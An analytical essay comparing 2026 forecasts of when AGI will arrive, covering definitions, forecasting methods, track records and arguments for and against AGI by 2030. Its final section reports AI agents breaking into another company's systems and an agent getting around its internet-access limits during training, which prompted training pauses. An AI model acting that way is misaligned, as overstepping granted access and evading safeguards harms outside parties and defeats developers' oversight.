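In 2006, most people who expected AGI within a few years ran small projects or knew each other from mailing lists. In 2026, the group includes the heads of some of the largest AI developers. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in October that AGI could be two to three years away, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* in Tom's Guide. That month, the investor Nathan Benaich ended the list of nine predictions in his yearly *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027". Other forecasters don't expect AGI until the middle of the century or later.

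### Dates from 2027 to 2098

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, first forecasts a narrower event than AGI, the arrival of an "automated coder". This means AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August the group moved its dates slightly earlier again. A third member, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030.

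The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events in many fields). Under its demanding definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May.

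AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey of AI researchers in September 2026, though the 1,580 respondents had answered in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports the results. Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, has separate questions for a weaker and a stronger kind of general AI.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
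|---|---|---|
| Benaich, October 2026 | AGI, not defined | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Human-level cognition | 2028 or 2029 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
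| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI as the institute defines it, if it comes before 2100 | Median 2047 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 50% by 2098 |

### How much definitions and conditions explain

The experts' date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, and they gave that only an 80 percent chance. Multiplying the two answers gives a rough forecast without the assumption:

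| Year | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance passes 50 percent in the late 2050s, so the condition makes the experts' date seven or eight years earlier. The 20 percent chance by 2039 also shows that the typical expert does not rule out a fairly early date.

An automated coder is less than AGI, so part of the gap between the AI Futures Project and the experts comes from forecasting different events. But the group also forecasts a final milestone, AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is if anything a higher standard of ability than the institute's. Halstead thinks this is quite unlikely to take more than five years after the automated coder, allowing for AI speeding up the production of computers. Five years after Lifland's date is 2035,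 15 years before the experts' median. The institute's cost limit and its requirement that most panellists agree AGI exists may add a few years, but most of the gap seems to come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey put the date when machines can take over every occupation 56 years after the date when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. These forecasts seem inconsistent, because an occupation consists of tasks, and AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. Sarma and colleagues found that changing how a survey asks about the same event can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, and that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

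### What forecasters measure

In 2006, Peter Voss based his forecast on his belief that all the necessary techniques existed, and J. Storrs Hall based his on the price of computers. Neither could measure how close any program was to AGI. The AI Futures Project extends trends in what AI systems do, and anyone can check its arithmetic.

The group's preferred method starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that they work twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to working 20 times as fast. In the simplest version of the model:

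months to go = doubling time × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (present speed − 1))

The table applies the formula to his estimates and some alternatives, counting from August 2026.

| Present speed with AI | Doubling time | Months to go | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 5 months | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2 times | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 times | 5 months | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 times | 5 months | 44 | April 2030 |
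| 2 times | 10 months | 42 | early 2030 |

The figures of 1.04 and 1.2 come from a METR study, and METR thinks they were too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Even the lowest figure gives a date in 2030. The forecast therefore depends mainly on the assumption that the gain will keep doubling. On Kokotajlo's estimates, it must double more than four times.

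The evidence for the doubling time is weaker. Anthropic's staff estimated a speedup of 1.25 times in autumn 2025 and 4 times in spring 2026. The AI Futures Project thinks the staff probably exaggerate, but argues that a constant exaggeration would not obscure three doublings in seven months. But the first survey covered heavy users, and the second may not have been comparable. Like Voss's projection, this part of the forecast depends on a company's staff judging their own work.

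The group also extrapolated METR's time horizons and AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is encouraging, but the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. A member had already said in April, in the discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), that studies of programming speed could be much better evidence than time horizons. Saying beforehand what would change a forecast makes it harder to fit the evidence to a conclusion afterwards.

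### Who is forecasting, and when they could be wrong

Hassabis, like Voss and Goertzel before him, is trying to build the AGI he predicts. He has acknowledged that he used some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. In January 2025 he expected AGI in three to five years, in December 2025 in five to ten, and in October 2026 in two to three. The last forecast points to 2028 or 2029, which is within the range he gave in January 2025, although news reports present it as a large shift toward an earlier date.

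People at leading AI companies have a commercial interest in their forecasts, but that does not make the forecasts wrong, and they also see new systems before anyone else. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies. The interviews cannot show whether the companies' staff were better informed or more biased. The same difference affects the AI Impacts survey, which probably includes too few people from leading companies because they publish less at the conferences it sampled. The AI Futures Project sells no AI, but it campaigns for regulation and its reputation is tied to *AI 2027*.

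Unlike Voss's 2006 forecast, a median date sets no clear deadline, because a forecaster whose median is mid-2028 thinks the event is as likely to come after that date as before it. Halstead's figures are easier to judge. He gave a 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035, so if none exists by the later date, something he gave a one-in-five chance will have happened.

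Benaich's prediction sets a deadline but doesn't define AGI, which, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, leaves no standard to judge it by. Benaich does grade his own predictions every year, and counted two of his previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Hassabis has described a test for AGI, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. The test would be very hard to pass, but people could agree on whether a system had passed it.

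### How recent forecasts have fared

No forecast of AGI has yet come true, so nobody can tell from past successes who is good at making them. Forecasts of smaller advances can now be checked, and many predicted slower progress than occurred. In a tournament that began in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of the gold-medal result it achieved at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, and experts gave it an 8.6 percent chance (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

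In spring 2026 the institute asked how long a task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The median answers were about three and a half hours. While the survey was still open, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The largest surprise was in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a median forecast of a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. Each of these famous unsolved problems carries a million-dollar prize. The researchers in AI Impacts' survey had expected AI to solve such a problem in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians may need years to confirm it.

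In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared many such forecasts with results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. Experts did somewhat better. They expected, for instance, that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue would reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion by July. Of Todd's own five formal forecasts, three were within the range he had given and two were much too slow. Only his revenue forecast may prove too high.

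Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that events they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), published on the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, is harsher and counts four of five settled predictions as failures, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Both assessments depend on which predictions each author chose.

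The verdict on a forecast can also depend on how its wording is read. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Claude had written more than 90 percent of the code Anthropic was adding to its own software. If Amodei meant only Anthropic's code, his prediction came true by this measure, but more than a year later than he said. But he had not limited the prediction to Anthropic, and as a claim about all code it failed.

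*AI 2027* has done fairly well so far. The AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. The scenario correctly described fast growth in automated programming but wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026. Lifland said on episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, so it was not just an extreme case.

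Forecasters who underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests were more accurate about its economic effects. Todd and most others expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there has been none. Their errors are a good reason to expect further rapid progress on tests, but a weaker reason to expect AGI sooner, if AGI means a system that can do nearly every kind of office work.

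### The case for AGI by about 2030

Todd's case, which he published in March 2025, starts from four sources of progress: larger models, training them to reason, giving them more time to think, and software that lets them work through long tasks. He expected all four to continue until at least 2028. The compute used for training was growing fourfold a year and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient, so effective compute was growing twelvefold. Five years of this gives:

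12⁵ ≈ 250,000

That is close to the increase he estimated between GPT-2, which could barely keep to a subject for a few paragraphs, and GPT-4. A similar increase after GPT-4 would come by about 2028. He thought AI might then reason better than people and complete weeks-long projects on its own.

He also argued that such growth could not continue much beyond 2030, because money, electricity and researchers would run short. By then, either AI would be good enough to speed up its own development, or progress would slow. The chance of AGI in any one year would therefore be highest before about 2030.

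Results since then support the first half of the argument. All four sources have continued to work, revenue has grown enough to pay for larger models, and AI has improved at the faster rate seen since 2024. The second half remains untested. We can know when growth in compute must slow without knowing how much compute AGI needs, so growth could slow before AGI arrives.

Evidence from ordinary work is encouraging but more modest. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged AI on more than 6,000 written tasks from many occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60 percent in mid-2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The improvement was broad and gradual. If it continues, AI will succeed at most such tasks 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030, but only to a minimally sufficient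 standard. The study left out tasks that a language model could not attempt.

A threefold acceleration of AI progress could make up for slower growth in compute, but in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), superforecasters put the probability of such an acceleration at only 8 percent and experts put it at 20 percent. Forecasters raised the estimate to 18 percent for a scenario in which AI outperforms human researchers on projects lasting a month.

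### The case against

The writer Yarrow Bouchard argued in 2025 that the chance of AGI within seven years was less than 0.1 percent. Tom Davidson's formula, which ignores everything AI has learned to do, gives 1.9 percent for the same seven years if the first-year chance is set at 1/300, and 0.65 percent if it is set at 1/1,000. An estimate below 0.1 percent requires strong evidence that AI is on the wrong path.

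Bouchard's main evidence was that language models need far more examples than people do to learn something new, and so cope badly with unfamiliar situations. Self-driving cars, for instance, still worked only in selected areas with human support. Critics replied that a machine much faster and cheaper than a person could still do the job even if it learned less efficiently. The dispute is again partly about definitions, because Bouchard required AGI to learn from as few examples as a person does.

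A critic told Bouchard they expected AI to transform mathematics within two years. Bouchard thought language models were only helping mathematicians search for existing results, but agreed that a model would have had a novel idea if it read the literature and came up with new proofs. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026. OpenAI warned that some of its proofs might contain errors, but if even a fair number are correct, Bouchard was wrong that language models were limited to this kind of search. The argument about learning from few examples still stands.

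Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2022 that no language model would ever learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 got this right within a year. In September 2026 he still maintained that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. His failed example weakens that claim but does not refute it. The claim also implies little about when AGI will arrive, since in early 2025 he expected AGI by other methods within several years. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares his views on the danger of AI with those of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist. The two agree about what AI can do now, but disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from failures.

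The most quoted evidence for the sceptics is a March 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The journalist Taylor Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about existing methods, so the result doesn't show when respondents expected AGI. Companies have since changed their methods as well as building larger models, so the systems of late 2026 are not a clean test of the respondents' view.

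The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Just over 52 percent thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, yet 66 percent thought it already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 18 percent therefore gave both answers, and some of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon.

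### Whether GPT-6 Astra is already AGI

In the same poll, 22 percent said AGI already existed. Cybernews had defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, including tasks it wasn't trained to do. This definition is much easier to meet than the Forecasting Research Institute's.

The dispute grew after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and announced that it had "saturated" the ARC-AGI-3 test. The Spanish newspaper Expansión printed the headline "AGI has arrived", while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus denied that Astra was AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation did not claim that Astra was AGI, and the model had scored much lower on the foundation's standard harness.

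There is a good case that Astra is AGI under a loose definition, and perhaps earlier models were too. Nobody has shown that it meets the institute's definition, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation. Hassabis says today's systems still have unreliable memories, make simple reasoning errors and cannot keep learning from experience. If Benaich calls some successor of Astra AGI in 2027, critics will be able to reject the label by using a stricter definition, even if they agree with him about what the system can do.

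### What the training pauses do to the forecasts

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its AI agents broke into another company's systems. In September an agent got around limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It also shelved a new version of Astra planned for October. Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

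These pauses matter most for the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as technically possible. The group had not been clear about this before August, though some members had already been assuming it. If companies or governments slow AI down and an automated coder arrives later than forecast, that will not mean the group misjudged the technology. Goertzel's 2006 forecasts similarly depended on funding.

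A reader who wants to know what will actually happen has to add the chance of a slowdown. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that there is a 30 percent chance of a long one, and that it would cut the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from Halstead's 60 percent to 20 percent:

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

The pauses so far would change the result much less. A two-week pause is short compared with the 21 months in Kokotajlo's simple model. Researchers can also keep working on algorithms while training is paused, and competitors may not pause at all. Google announced its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, a few days after OpenAI's September pause.

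The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus ask when AGI will arrive in the real world, so their dates already reflect whatever chance their forecasters gave to a slowdown. But both sets of forecasts in the table were made before OpenAI announced its first pause.
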